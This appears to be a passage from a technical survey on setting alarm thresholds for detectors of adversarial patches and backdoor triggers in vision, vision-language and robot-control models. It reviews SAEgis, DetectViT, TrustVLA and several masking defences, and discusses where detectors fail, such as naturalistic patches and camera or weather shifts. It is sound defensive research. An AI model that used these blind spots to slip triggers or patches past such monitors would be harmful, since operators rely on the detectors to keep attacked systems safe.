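Measuring the false-alarm rate on new images adds more uncertainty, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out, because the test set is finite too. Suppose the operator runs the finished detector on 300 more clean images, chosen independently, and none raises an alarm. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the probability of this result is

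(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If a detector raises no alarms on 300 independent clean images, the operator can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below about 1%, but can't claim that it is zero. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would pass this test 4.9% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% would pass 22% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent clean images without an alarm.

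### Calibrate the largest region score

An operator can easily get the threshold badly wrong when a detector scores regions. Suppose the detector divides each frame into a 12-by-12 grid of 144 regions. The operator collects the region scores from many clean frames, sets the threshold at their 95th percentile, and wrongly expects 5% of clean frames to raise an alarm.

But a frame raises an alarm if any of its regions exceeds the threshold. If the regions are independent, the probability that none does is 0.95¹⁴⁴, or about 0.0006, so 99.9% of clean frames raise an alarm. About seven regions exceed the threshold in an average clean frame.

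For a false-alarm rate of 5% per image, the share q of region scores below the threshold must satisfy q¹⁴⁴ = 0.95. This gives q = 0.99964, which puts the threshold at about the 99.96th percentile.

In real footage, the scores of different regions are correlated, since a hedge or a brick wall may cover dozens of regions. If all 144 scores rose and fell together, a threshold at the 99.96th percentile would flag only 0.04% of clean frames. That is much stricter than the operator intended, and the detector would miss attacks as a result. Actual footage lies somewhere between this extreme and fully independent scores, but the operator doesn't know where.

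The operator calibrates the threshold on the score that triggers the alarm, which is the largest region score in an image. To do this, the operator runs the whole detector on each calibration image, keeps only the largest region score, and applies the rank formula to these maxima. With 999 images, this means sorting 999 maxima instead of 143,856 region scores. The maxima already reflect any correlation between regions, so the operator doesn't have to estimate it.

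The same approach works for a detector that uses several region sizes, or for two detectors that can each raise an alarm. The operator puts the scores on a common scale, takes the largest for each image, and calibrates the threshold on those maximum scores. AutoDetect also needs this calibration. It compares an image's largest error with a distribution fitted to all the region errors, so its suggested threshold of 0.95 doesn't give a false-alarm rate of 5% per image.

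### A quantile from 100 clean images

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. SAEgis sets its threshold directly from the scores of clean inputs. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the model's internal activations as 32,768 features, at most 64 of which can be active at a time.

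The researchers compared 800 clean images with 100 attacked ones and selected the 256 features whose activity increased most under attack. A new image's score is the average number of these features active in each region the model divides the image into. Because the features were chosen using attacked images, the score does not measure unusualness alone. The researchers also tried using the autoencoder's reconstruction error as the score, but it hardly differed between clean and attacked images.

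The threshold is the 98% quantile of scores from 100 images, all clean, and was intended to give a false-alarm rate of 2%. With so few images, it matters exactly which score is used. Using the 98th-lowest score would give an expected false-alarm rate of 3/101, or about 3%. The rank formula selects the 99th, which would lower the expected rate to 2/101, or about 2%. Even then, the actual rate for a single calibration set would fall between 0.4% and 4.7% nine times in ten.

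The paper reports precision instead of false-alarm rates, but each test used 100 clean and 100 attacked images, so the number of false alarms can be calculated from the results. A detector that catches T attacks with precision P raises T(1/P − 1) false alarms. For example, catching 92 attacks with a precision of 69.1% means raising about 41 false alarms.

The version of SAEgis that combines three layers of the model raised between 0 and 5 false alarms per 100 clean images when all the images came from the same dataset, and between 1 and 22 when the test images came from a different one. It raised 22 when the researchers selected the features and set the threshold on medical images, then tested on everyday ones. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal numbers with their averages for clean and attacked images, flagged all 100 clean images in two of these tests.

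A change of dataset can also make the threshold too high. The researchers set up a one-layer version on everyday images and tested it on medical ones. When they selected features using an attack called SSA-CWA, the clean medical images activated more of them than the everyday images had, and 41 of the 100 clean images raised false alarms. When they selected features using another attack, M-Attack, the medical images activated fewer. Only one clean image raised a false alarm, but the detector missed 34 of the 100 attacked images.

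Moving the threshold can't fix every detection failure. When the researchers selected features using SSA-CWA and tested on M-Attack, the one-layer version caught only 35% of the attacks on one dataset. The scores of clean and attacked images overlapped so much that no threshold would have separated them well. These attacks all alter the whole image slightly, so the detection rates don't carry over to patches. However, a change of image source could make a patch detector's threshold unreliable in the same way.

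### Three standard deviations above the mean

*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the threshold from a mean and a standard deviation. Its detector is designed to find backdoor triggers in vision transformers, which divide an image into regions. Each layer of these models has several components called attention heads, and each head assigns a weight to every region. On a clean image, different heads concentrate on different regions. A conspicuous trigger tends to make all the heads concentrate on the same place, while a faint trigger spread over the whole image affects some heads more than others.

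DetectViT computes two scores from the attention heads' weights. The first is the average cosine similarity between pairs of heads. The second uses entropy to measure how spread out each head's weights are, then takes the variance across heads. DetectViT takes each score's highest value across all layers and raises an alarm if either exceeds its threshold. For the BadCLIP attack, the similarity at its peak layer averaged 0.998 on triggered images and 0.878 on clean ones.

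To set each threshold, Huang and colleagues score 64 or 128 images from an unrelated dataset and calculate

threshold = m + 3s,

where m is the mean of the scores and s is their standard deviation. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, 0.135% of them lie above this threshold. Huang and colleagues accordingly put the false-alarm rate below 0.15%, but DetectViT has two scores that can each raise an alarm, so the rate could reach 0.27% even if both are perfectly normal.

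Assuming that scores are normally distributed greatly reduces the number of images needed to set the threshold. The rank formula needs at least 740 images for a target of 0.135%, whereas the three-sigma rule extrapolates beyond the highest score in a much smaller set. However, a small set gives little evidence of whether the extrapolation is right. Only about one in six sets of 128 images would contain any score above the true three-sigma point. For some distributions, as many as 10% of scores lie more than three standard deviations above the mean.

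The false-alarm rates on clean test images were much higher than 0.15%. The table gives these rates for four of the seven calibration datasets, with 128 images from each. Each column covers a different attack, with its own model and test images.

| Calibration images | BadViT | TrojViT | BadCLIP | BadVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 1.58% | 5.94% | 0.17% | 3.00% |
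| Food101 (dishes) | 9.39% | 11.81% | 8.52% | 2.95% |
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 3.80% | 3.66% | 5.63% | 5.84% |
| PASCAL VOC (everyday scenes) | 1.92% | 13.73% | 2.65% | 0.16% |

With 64 images from Food101, the rate for TrojViT was 20.33%. Huang and colleagues call DetectViT robust to the choice of calibration images. Its detection rates were robust, staying between 89% and 100% for every dataset with 128 images, but its false-alarm rates were not.

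Huang and colleagues checked whether the scores of clean inputs were normally distributed. For three of the four models, they nearly were. For TrojViT, 99.09% of the scores lay within three standard deviations of the mean, compared with 99.73% for a normal distribution. Huang and colleagues regard this as close too, but false alarms come from the scores outside that range, which made up 0.91% of the total, more than three times the 0.27% expected under a normal distribution.

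Still, 0.91% doesn't explain the false-alarm rate for TrojViT. The similarity score alone produced a false-alarm rate of 4.22%. The normality check on that score used the mean and standard deviation of the clean test images, whereas the threshold used those of the iNaturalist images. Most of the excess therefore probably comes from the difference between the two image sources, and some from chance in a set of 128.

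Another of their experiments supports this. They replaced the three-sigma rule with the 99th percentile of the calibration scores, which doesn't assume a normal distribution. With two scores, the false-alarm rate should have been about 2% at most. It was 4.29% for BadViT, 5.14% for TrojViT, 0.52% for BadCLIP and 6.32% for BadVision. Changing the rule doesn't help much if the calibration images aren't exchangeable with the images the detector will see. An operator with a working camera can calibrate on images from that camera instead of pictures of food.

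### Calibrating on harmless noise

Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, calibrated their detector on images that are unusual but harmless. The detector protects models that use camera images and written instructions to control a robot. It compares the model's visual input with readings from the robot's joint sensors, which a printed patch can't affect.

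From the joint positions and the camera's known location, the detector works out which regions of the image should show the robot. It then uses Mahalanobis distances to judge whether the features of each region k look more like the robot or more like the background, and turns the results into weights π_k that add up to 1. If d_k is the distance from region k to the nearest region that should show the robot, the anomaly score is

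S = √(the sum over k of π_k d_k²).

The score is zero if all the weight falls where the robot should be. If an adversarial patch draws 10% of the weight to a spot eight regions away, the score is √(0.1 × 64), or about 2.5.

To set the threshold, Wang and colleagues pasted patches of random noise onto clean training images and chose a value at which fewer than 5% of these images triggered an alarm. They then tested the detector on two robot-control models, OpenVLA and π₀, in four groups of simulated tasks. On average, it detected 97.8% of attacked frames for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π₀, with false-alarm rates of 1.7% and 0.9% on clean frames. No group had a false-alarm rate above 3.0%.

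Adding noise patches to the calibration images stops the detector from flagging some unusual inputs that aren't attacks. The operator of a car-park camera could similarly add images of printed T-shirts, posters and advertising on vans. But the detector will then miss any attack that raises the score no more than these harmless patterns do.

The 5% limit applies to images with noise patches and doesn't guarantee any particular rate on clean frames. An operator who wants to control both rates could calculate one threshold from clean frames and another from frames with harmless patterns, then use the higher one.

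Wang and colleagues also tested the detector on a real robot, and it detected the attack in all 20 attacked trials. By the same calculation as for the 300 clean images, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% after 20 independent trials with no misses, at the same level of confidence.

The three practices compare as follows. The detection rates are for different kinds of attack, so they don't show which detector is best.

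| Detector | Images used for the threshold | Rule | False-alarm rate on clean images | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, three layers | 100 clean images | 98% quantile, for a target of 2% | 0% to 5% on the same dataset, 1% to 22% on a different one | 90% to 100% |
| DetectViT | 64 or 128 images from an unrelated dataset | Mean plus three standard deviations, for a target below 0.15% | 0.16% to 20.33% | 89% to 100% |
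| Wang and colleagues | Clean training images with noise patches | Under 5% of these raise an alarm | 1.7% and 0.9% on average | 97.8% and 93.8% on average |

### New cameras and bad weather

A threshold that was right at calibration can become wrong when the images change. Wang and colleagues rotated the simulated camera without updating the position stored in the detector. After a 5-degree rotation, the score separated these frames from normal ones with an AUROC of about 0.95, although there was no attack. They suggest using this to detect when something has knocked the camera out of place. That would be useful, but the false-alarm rate would be high until somebody corrected the stored position.

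Even a moderate shift in the scores can change the false-alarm rate substantially, because the threshold lies in the tail of the distribution. Suppose clean scores are normally distributed and the threshold is at their 99th percentile, which is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If rain raises every score by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate increases from 1% to about 9%. If fog lowers every score by the same amount, because it blurs details that are hard for an autoencoder to reconstruct, the rate drops to 0.04%. Fog may also lower the scores of attacked frames, so the detector could miss more attacks even as false alarms fall.

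A high AUROC under new conditions doesn't rule out this problem. When Wang and colleagues changed the lighting and background in their simulations, AUROC remained above 0.9 for every attack. But if the new lighting raised all the scores equally, AUROC would stay the same while the old threshold produced many more false alarms.

For changes that the operator can anticipate, Angelopoulos and Bates describe setting separate thresholds for separate groups. The false-alarm rate on night frames, for example, can be much higher than the overall rate. The operator can avoid this by applying the rank formula to day and night frames separately, which requires at least 99 calibration images in each group for a target of 1%. Choosing the group by the clock or a weather report is safer than choosing it by the image, because an attacker may be able to influence how the image looks.

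None of this covers unexpected changes. After installing a new camera or lens, or updating the vision model whose features the score uses, the operator should collect new calibration images and set the threshold again.

### Video frames are not independent

At 25 frames per second, a camera records 999 frames in 40 seconds. If the operator calibrates on those, the rank formula still gives a threshold, but all the frames show the same parked cars in the same light, so they aren't exchangeable with a frame from that evening. Sampling one frame every ten minutes for a week gives 1,008 frames, which represent normal conditions much better but still include only one week's weather.

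Tests have the same problem. For their main comparison, Wang and colleagues used 280 clean frames in each group of tasks, taken from 40 runs with seven frames each. If a detector raised no alarms on 280 independent frames, its false-alarm rate would be below 1.1% with 95% confidence. But if the seven frames from a run always gave the same result, there would be only 40 independent tests, and the limit would be 7.2%. A common approximation for the cases in between is

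effective number of frames = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of frames per run and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ = 0.5, the 280 frames carry about as much information as 70 independent ones.

False alarms also come in bursts. If the strawberry lorry stays in view for 20 minutes and every frame raises an alarm, that one lorry causes 30,000 alarms. The long-run rate may still be 1%, but the operator will see none for days and then thousands in a row.

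Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking a calibration program by repeatedly shuffling the clean scores and splitting them into a calibration part and a test part. The average error rate over all the splits should be close to the target. This check can expose programming mistakes, but it can't show whether future frames will differ from past ones, because shuffling makes the two parts exchangeable. Shuffling will also put frames taken a fraction of a second apart into both parts.

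To estimate how the threshold will perform after deployment, the operator should split the footage by whole days, calibrating on some days and testing on later ones. Two weeks of footage provide only 14 days to split, so the estimate will still be rough no matter how many frames the camera has recorded.

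## Weighing false alarms against missed attacks

Calibration lets the operator reach a chosen false-alarm rate, such as 1% or 0.1%, but doesn't help choose the rate. A lower rate means more missed attacks, and how many more depends on the detector. AUROC, which most comparisons report, may not show this increase at all.

### Two detectors with the same AUROC

Two hypothetical detectors, A and B, both have an AUROC of 0.95. Detector A scores 90% of attacked frames higher than any clean frame. The other 10% carry naturalistic patches and can't be distinguished from clean frames by their scores. Detector B scores 90% of clean frames lower than any attacked frame. The other 10% show hedges, posters and strawberry lorries, and can't be distinguished from attacked frames by their scores.

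For both detectors, the attacked frame certainly wins 90% of comparisons with a clean frame, and wins half of the rest:

AUROC = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate of A | Detection rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.0% | 1% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 10% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 91.0% | 100% |

To keep B's false-alarm rate at 0.1%, the threshold has to be higher than the scores of 99% of the difficult clean frames. It is therefore also higher than the scores of 99% of the attacked frames, so B misses them. B is the better detector only if the operator can accept false alarms on about a tenth of clean frames.

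Real detectors are usually less extreme. If the scores for clean and attacked inputs both followed normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.95 would put their means 2.33 standard deviations apart. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector would then catch 22% of attacks.

An ordinary ROC plot is little help at very low false-alarm rates. On a plot 10 cm wide, rates below 0.1% occupy a strip a tenth of a millimetre wide, which contributes at most 0.001 to the AUROC. A logarithmic horizontal axis makes this region readable by giving the range from 0.01% to 0.1% as much space as the range from 10% to 100%. The left end of the curve is also the least certain. With 1,000 clean test images, a rate of 0.1% means a single false alarm, so the one or two most unusual clean images determine the threshold.

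### When attacks are rare

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one frame in 10,000 contains an adversarial patch. The detector catches 97.8% of attacked frames and raises false alarms on 1.7% of clean ones, the averages that Wang and colleagues measured for one of their robot-control models. A million frames then include 100 attacked ones, which raise about 98 alarms, and 999,900 clean ones, which raise about 17,000. The share of alarms that are real is

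97.8 / (97.8 + 16,998) ≈ 0.6%.

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. The detector raises about 1,800 false alarms in that hour and an average of about 11 real ones.

An alarm still multiplies the odds of an attack by about 58 (the detection rate of 0.978 divided by the false alarm rate of 0.017), raising them from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 175. If there is no alarm, the chance that the frame contains a patch drops to about 1 in 450,000.

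Even if the detector caught every attack, the share of alarms that are real would stay at about 0.6%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent clean frames without an alarm.

An attack rate of one frame in 10,000 is probably too high an estimate for most cameras. Attacked frames come in stretches, since a person carrying a patch might be in view for 30 seconds, or 900 frames. At that rate, such a visit would happen every three and a half days. If it happened once a year instead, only about one alarm in 18,000 would be real.

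### Putting a price on the two mistakes

Whether 1,800 false alarms an hour are too many depends on what they cost. Let C_false be the cost of responding to a clean frame, C_miss the loss from an attacked frame that gets through, and p the share of frames that are attacked. The likelihood ratio of a score s is

L(s) = (how often attacked frames score s) / (how often clean frames score s).

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a frame with score s is an attack are L(s) × p/(1 − p). Raising an alarm is cheaper on average when these odds, multiplied by C_miss, exceed C_false. The operator should therefore raise an alarm when

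L(s) > (1 − p) C_false / (p C_miss).

If p is 1/10,000 and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 0.9999/0.1, or about 10. The detector should then raise an alarm for any score at least ten times as common among attacked frames as among clean ones. A frame right at that threshold has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attack, but a miss is bad enough to justify the alarm.

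The likelihood ratio at the threshold is the slope of the ROC curve at that point, so the operator should lower the threshold until the slope has fallen to 10. Detector A's curve rises vertically to 90% and then has a slope of only 0.1, so the best threshold is at the corner. B's curve has a slope of exactly 10 until it reaches 100%, so the attacks it catches only just offset its false alarms. The losses below are for a million frames, with one false alarm as the unit.

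| Detector | Missed attacked frames | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100,000 |
| A, at the corner of its curve | 10 | 0 | 10,000 |
| B, at a false-alarm rate of 10% | 0 | 99,990 | 99,990 |
| 97.8% detection, 1.7% false alarms | 2.2 | 16,998 | about 19,200 |

Detector B has an AUROC of 0.95 but reduces the loss by only 10 units out of 100,000. The detector in the last row reduces it by four-fifths, even though more than 99% of its alarms are false. But if a miss were less than 174 times as bad as a false alarm, running that detector at this threshold would be worse than having no detector.

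To apply the rule, the operator needs to know how often clean and attacked frames get each score. Calibration images show this for clean frames, but for attacked frames the operator can only estimate it from patches that already exist. The ratio of 58 is an average over all scores above the threshold, so frames just above the threshold may have a ratio well below 10.

The ratio also doesn't have to rise with the anomaly score. A frame taken with a plastic bag over the lens may be more unusual than any frame with a patch, but it isn't evidence of a patch. An operator who has footage of such faults can handle them separately, for example with a simple check for a covered lens.

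The rule assumes, too, that every false alarm costs the same, but later ones cost more if the guards have learned to dismiss alarms.

### Waiting for five alarms in a row

A cheap remedy is to notify the guard only when five frames in a row raise an alarm. At 30 frames a second, this adds a sixth of a second of delay. If the frames are independent, the probability that all five attacked frames raise an alarm is

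0.978⁵ ≈ 0.89,

so detection falls from 97.8% to 89%. The corresponding probability for clean frames is 0.017⁵, or about 1.4 in a billion. The 1,800 false alarms an hour would shrink to about one every nine months.

But false alarms come in bursts, so the frames aren't independent. Let c be the probability that a false alarm on one clean frame is followed by another on the next. The share of frames that complete a run of five false alarms is 0.017 × c⁴.

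| c | False alarms per hour after requiring five in a row |
|---|---|
| 1.7% (independent frames) | 0.00015 |
| 50% | 115 |
| 90% | 1,205 |
| 99% | 1,764 |

With c at 90%, false alarms come in runs that last a third of a second on average, which is short for anything in a car park. The rule removes only a third of them at that setting, and 4% when c is 99%.

Grouping the alarms helps the guard more. With c at 99%, the 1,800 hourly false alarms form only about 18 separate runs, so a system that sends one notification per run would interrupt the guard about 18 times an hour.

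Correlation between frames also affects detection. The 89% applies to a single stretch of five frames, and a patch in view for 30 seconds spans many such stretches. If frames were independent, the detector would almost certainly catch the patch in one of them. But if it misses the patch because the person is standing sideways, it may keep missing it for the whole visit. The share of visits that raise an alarm is therefore more useful to the operator than the share of frames.

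Requiring four alarms in five frames is less strict. If the frames were independent, this rule would detect 99.5% of attacks and raise about one false alarm a day. Spreading the five frames over a minute would filter out false alarms from a passing headlight or a gust through the hedge, but not from a lorry that parks for 20 minutes.

Calibrating the operator's chosen rule directly is better than multiplying probabilities. If the rule requires five high scores in a row, the lowest of the five determines whether a notification is sent. The operator can compute this lowest score for many stretches of clean footage from different days and apply the rank formula to the results.

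### What each response costs

The harm done by a false alarm depends on what the system does next. Saving the frame to a log does almost none. Asking a guard to look takes up the guard's attention, and at ten seconds per alarm, 1,800 alarms an hour would take five hours of work for every hour of footage. A safe stop may delay a warehouse robot by a few seconds, but a car that brakes on a motorway puts people in danger. The system can also mask the suspect area and carry on, but it then loses part of the picture.

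One score can have a separate threshold for each response. If the loss from a false stop is a tenth of the loss from a miss, the likelihood ratio threshold under the cost rule is about 1,000 instead of 10. C_miss should include only the loss that the response would prevent. Logging is no substitute for a response that acts in time, because an attack can succeed before anyone reads the log.

### When masking erases the wrong things

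*PatchZero* (2023) describes a simple masking defence that classifies each pixel as attacked or clean and replaces the attacked ones with mean pixel values. Designers of such defences usually check for harm by measuring the vision model's accuracy on clean images. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *False Positives Matter* that this check is too weak, because a defence can erase faces and shop windows while the person detector still finds every pedestrian.

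Researchers compared the masks that several defences drew with the true outlines of the patches. For each defence, they calculated the share of masked pixels that lay outside any patch. They also counted the images with noticeable wrong masking, where the wrongly masked pixels exceeded 10% of the correctly masked ones. This threshold allows for slight errors around a patch's edge. They counted a patch as found if the mask covered at least half of it.

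The results below are for photographs of pedestrians wearing a flower-like patch. SAC is a network trained to outline patches, and SATED is Jing and colleagues' own defence.

| Defence | Images with noticeable wrong masking | Share of masked pixels outside the patch | Patches found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 5.9% | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Jedi | 14.6% | 80.1% | 5.2% |
| PAD | 87.5% | 61.5% | 55.2% |
| NutNet | 99.7% | 63.6% | 85.4% |
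| SATED | 1.0% | 1.4% | 84.8% |

SAC makes few wrong masks mainly because it masks so little. NutNet finds the most patches, but nearly two-thirds of what it masks is ordinary scenery. This problem doesn't show up in accuracy on clean photographs, where the object detector Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 97.1% without a defence and 97.0% with either NutNet or PAD. The criticism also covers PAD, an earlier design by some of the same researchers.

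Every image in this comparison contained a patch, so these figures show how much a defence erases besides the patch, not how often it raises a false alarm. An operator would also want to know how often it masks part of a clean frame.

SATED gives a vision-language model the image and a written description of patches as limited in area, meant to mislead, and inconsistent with the scene in meaning or style. The model lists suspicious areas, checks whether each belongs in its surroundings, and reconsiders those that do. A shop window belongs in a street, for instance, so it should be left unchanged. A segmentation model then outlines the areas that are still suspicious, and an image generator fills them in.

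Jing and colleagues credit the check against the surroundings with reducing false positives. It lowered the share of images with noticeable wrong masking from 1.7–5.2%, depending on the patch, to 0.3–4.9%. Because SATED's rate was already low without the check, most of its advantage over PAD and NutNet must come from the rest of the design. Running three large models on every frame would take a lot of compute, so SATED looks better suited to frames already flagged by a score that needs less.

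How the system fills the gap affects the vision model's accuracy. With one patch, YOLOv8's average precision was 79.3% when SATED painted the area black and 92.6% when it generated a replacement. With another, the figures were 89.9% and 91.4%. *DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) also uses generative models to disarm patches, in this case diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. However, a generated area shows something that was never there, so nobody should treat the repaired frame as evidence.

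The system can avoid much of the damage from false alarms by masking only the copy that goes to the vision model and keeping the original for people to look at. Faces and shop windows then remain visible in the recording. This doesn't help when the masked area contains something the model should have found, such as a child standing beside a bright poster.

### Masking at ten frames a second

Yankelev, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *AntiStyler*, set out to mask patches quickly without lowering accuracy on clean images. Their method adapts style transfer, a technique that can redraw a holiday photograph in the style of a painting. Style transfer describes style by how strongly pairs of a network's features occur together. If F_i(x) is the strength of feature i at position x, the entry for features i and j is

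G_ij = the sum over all positions x of F_i(x) × F_j(x).

The table of these numbers, called a Gram matrix, records textures and colours but not where they are. Yankelev and colleagues found that patches tend to produce larger entries than ordinary parts of a picture, as does random noise. They therefore run style transfer backwards, changing the image so that its style moves away from that of noise while its content stays the same. This changes patches a lot and ordinary areas very little. AntiStyler marks the pixels that changed most, removes isolated specks, smooths the result, and masks the areas that remain above a threshold.

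The following results are for Faster R-CNN on MS COCO photographs, under an attack that optimises the pixels inside a patch step by step. The time includes running Faster R-CNN itself.

| Defence | Time per image | Average precision, clean | Average precision, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.043 s | 45.8% | 22.3% |
| NutNet | 0.045 s | 36.7% | 31.5% |
| SAC | 0.078 s | 45.8% | 35.5% |
| AntiStyler | 0.093 s | 45.8% | 38.0% |
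| PAD | 55 s | 39.0% | 36.0% |

AntiStyler did best under attack and lost nothing on the clean images. NutNet lost 9 points on them, although its designers had reported an average loss of 0.4%. The abstract of *AntiStyler* gives a speed of 10 to 12 frames a second, enough to check every third frame from a camera that records 30 frames a second.

*AntiStyler* reports mixed results on clean images, although its abstract also claims no loss of performance on them. On photographs of people, clean average precision fell for five of the seven object detectors, by up to 3.2 points for YOLOv4, and rose for the other two. On Superstore, a set of photographs with physical patches, every defence lowered clean performance, and AntiStyler had the second-smallest loss. Its mistaken masks mostly covered vegetation and bright fabrics, which are both common in a car park with a hedge and shoppers.

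When Yankelev and colleagues enlarged the marked areas without removing isolated specks, average precision on clean images dropped to between 27% and 33%. Removing the specks brought it back to between 41% and 49%. Scattered wrong masks can damage a vision model's accuracy if there are enough of them.

AntiStyler needs no training, but its settings need tuning. Yankelev and colleagues tuned them separately for each dataset, using validation images with patches on them. For the photographs of people, the validation images included three of the patches used in the test. An operator with a new camera and no patches to tune on may see worse results. On three of the four naturalistic patches, AntiStyler slightly lowered YOLO11's average precision compared with no defence, for example from 38.1% to 35.2%.

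Masking frames without reporting it also creates a security problem, because nobody learns when someone is testing patches in the car park or when the system has been masking a harmless hedge for months. Logging each mask with the original frame easily solves this.

### Smoothing in proportion to the score

A hard cut treats two nearly identical regions very differently. With a threshold of 0.5, a region that scores 0.49 stays as it is, while one that scores 0.51 disappears. The alternative is to smooth each region by an amount that rises with its score:

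new region = (1 − w) × original region + w × blurred region,

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. If w equals the score, a naturalistic patch that scores 0.4 loses 40% of its fine detail instead of none. A garish patch that scores 0.95 loses nearly all of it.

This also damages some harmless regions that a hard cutoff would have left unchanged. A face that scores 0.3 loses 30% of its detail. Setting w to zero below some low score protects the plainest parts of the image, but faces, lettering and leaves may still be slightly blurred in every frame.

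ODDR, a defence by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, is less drastic because it simplifies suspicious squares instead of blanking them out. But it preserves the same share of information in every square it selects and leaves the rest of the image unchanged, so selecting a square is still a yes-or-no decision.

Whether gradual smoothing is worthwhile depends on how damage and benefit grow with w. Suppose the damage to a harmless region grows as w², and the harm that a patch can still do shrinks as (1 − w)². If q is the probability that the region belongs to a patch, the expected cost is

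(1 − q) C_false w² + q C_miss (1 − w)²,

where C_false is now the damage from smoothing a harmless region completely. The cheapest weight is

w = q C_miss / (q C_miss + (1 − q) C_false).

If we apply the earlier base rate and costs to a region instead of a frame, the weight is very nearly L/(L + 10), where L is the likelihood ratio. A region whose score is equally common with and without a patch (L = 1) gets a weight of 0.09. The weight is 0.5 at L = 10, which is the cost rule's threshold, and 0.9 at L = 90.

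If damage and benefit both grew in proportion to w, the best weight would always be 0 or 1, so the hard cut would be best. Gradual smoothing is better only if light blurring weakens patches a lot and harms ordinary objects little. That isn't certain, because attackers already optimise their patches to survive changes in contrast and noise, and a half-faded patch may still work.

### A cheap score first, a costly search afterwards

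A system can also respond to an alarm by examining the frame more closely. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents such a defence for robot-control models. It targets backdoor triggers, so its results don't apply directly to adversarial patches, but a closer check after an alarm would suit either.

The cheap score uses numbers that the model computes anyway. At each layer, TrustVLA converts the model's internal state for a region into an amount of evidence E, summed over the V words in the model's vocabulary, and then into an uncertainty:

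u = V / (E + 2V).

In a clean frame, uncertainty differs from region to region. A trigger tends to add evidence everywhere, which makes the regions' uncertainties more alike. If two regions have evidence V and 3V, their uncertainties are 0.33 and 0.20, a gap of 0.13. If a trigger multiplies both amounts of evidence by ten, the uncertainties fall to 0.08 and 0.03, a gap of 0.05. The anomaly score adds up five statistics of this kind, each scaled by its normal range in clean runs.

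When the score exceeds its threshold, TrustVLA searches for a small area that could be causing the high score. It picks out regions that receive more of the model's attention in late layers than overall, covers groups of them one at a time, and recomputes the score each time. A group has at most 16 regions, about 6% of the picture. If covering a group brings the score back to normal, TrustVLA fills that area in from its surroundings and lets the robot continue. If no group does, it reports a problem so that the robot can stop. A coloured filter over the whole lens should trigger this report, since there is no small area to remove.

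In simulated tasks with the backdoor attack BadVLA, the fast score took 13 to 18 milliseconds per call to the model, which needed about 107. With a trigger present, the search ran on 5% to 8% of calls in three of the four groups of tasks, raising the average detection time to between 34 and 49 milliseconds. In the fourth group, it ran on 2.7% of calls, and the average was 18 milliseconds. Dividing the increase in the first three groups by the share of calls searched gives roughly 0.4 seconds per search. Searching on every call would make the robot almost five times slower. At a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, the searches would add only about 7 milliseconds to the average call.

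A second stage like this reduces the harm from false alarms, so the operator can set a low threshold for the first stage. If a search filtered out 99% of the false alarms in the base-rate example and kept 95% of the real ones, the share of real alarms would rise from 0.6% to about 35%. This assumes that the search and the first score don't fail on the same inputs.

Fu and colleagues counted no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each of two backdoor attacks, BadVLA and INFUSE. The detector caught 1,989 of 2,000 attacked runs for BadVLA and all 2,000 for INFUSE. Having no false alarms is a strong result because a run can last hundreds of steps. If each run had 200 independent frames and a false-alarm rate of 1.7% per frame, 97% of clean runs would contain a false alarm. But counting by run makes detection easier, since a single alarm may be enough for a run to count as caught.

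Setting the threshold requires enough clean data to keep false alarms low. In a separate test on individual samples, the false-alarm rate fell from 17.2% with five clean calibration samples to 2.5% with 40, and the score caught every triggered sample in both cases.

Detection was easier than repair. BadVLA's trigger lowered the robot's success rate to zero in all four groups of tasks, and TrustVLA raised it to between 84.0% and 97.6%. When Fu and colleagues gave the repair step the trigger's true location, the average success rate rose from 90.2% to 96.1%. Much of the remaining loss therefore came from covering the wrong area. A physical robot stacked blocks successfully in 28 of 30 attempts without the trigger, 1 of 30 with it, and 24 of 30 with the trigger and TrustVLA.

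The covering test won't separate attacks from harmless oddities if the score measures only how unusual the picture looks, because covering the strawberry on the lorry would bring the score back to normal just as covering a patch would. TrustVLA's score responds to what a trigger does inside the model, so a harmless picture should affect it less. Fu and colleagues checked this with a plain white patch and a plain grey one, each covering 10% of the image, and neither raised an alarm in 20 runs, though a printed strawberry would be a harder test.

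## Testing on patches the detector has not seen

An attacker can use a new patch, so a detection rate measured on familiar patches may be far too high. Kumar and Agarwal (2026) measured the difference in *The Unseen Adversaries*. They pasted ten patches onto photographs from ImageNet and MS COCO, then trained simple classifiers to separate patched images from clean ones using features from a pretrained network. When the training and test images carried the same patch, the best combination, VGG16 features with an AdaBoost classifier, was right about 99% of the time.

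They then trained on one patch and tested on the other nine. The best combination was now the transformer ViT with a linear classifier, at 79.9% on MS COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. AdaBoost was among the classifiers whose results fell the most, so results on familiar patches would have been a poor guide for a developer choosing a design. On MS COCO, average accuracy ranged from 73% to 86% depending on which of the ten patches they used for training.

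These accuracies leave the false-alarm rate open. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images,

detection rate − false-alarm rate = 2 × accuracy − 1.

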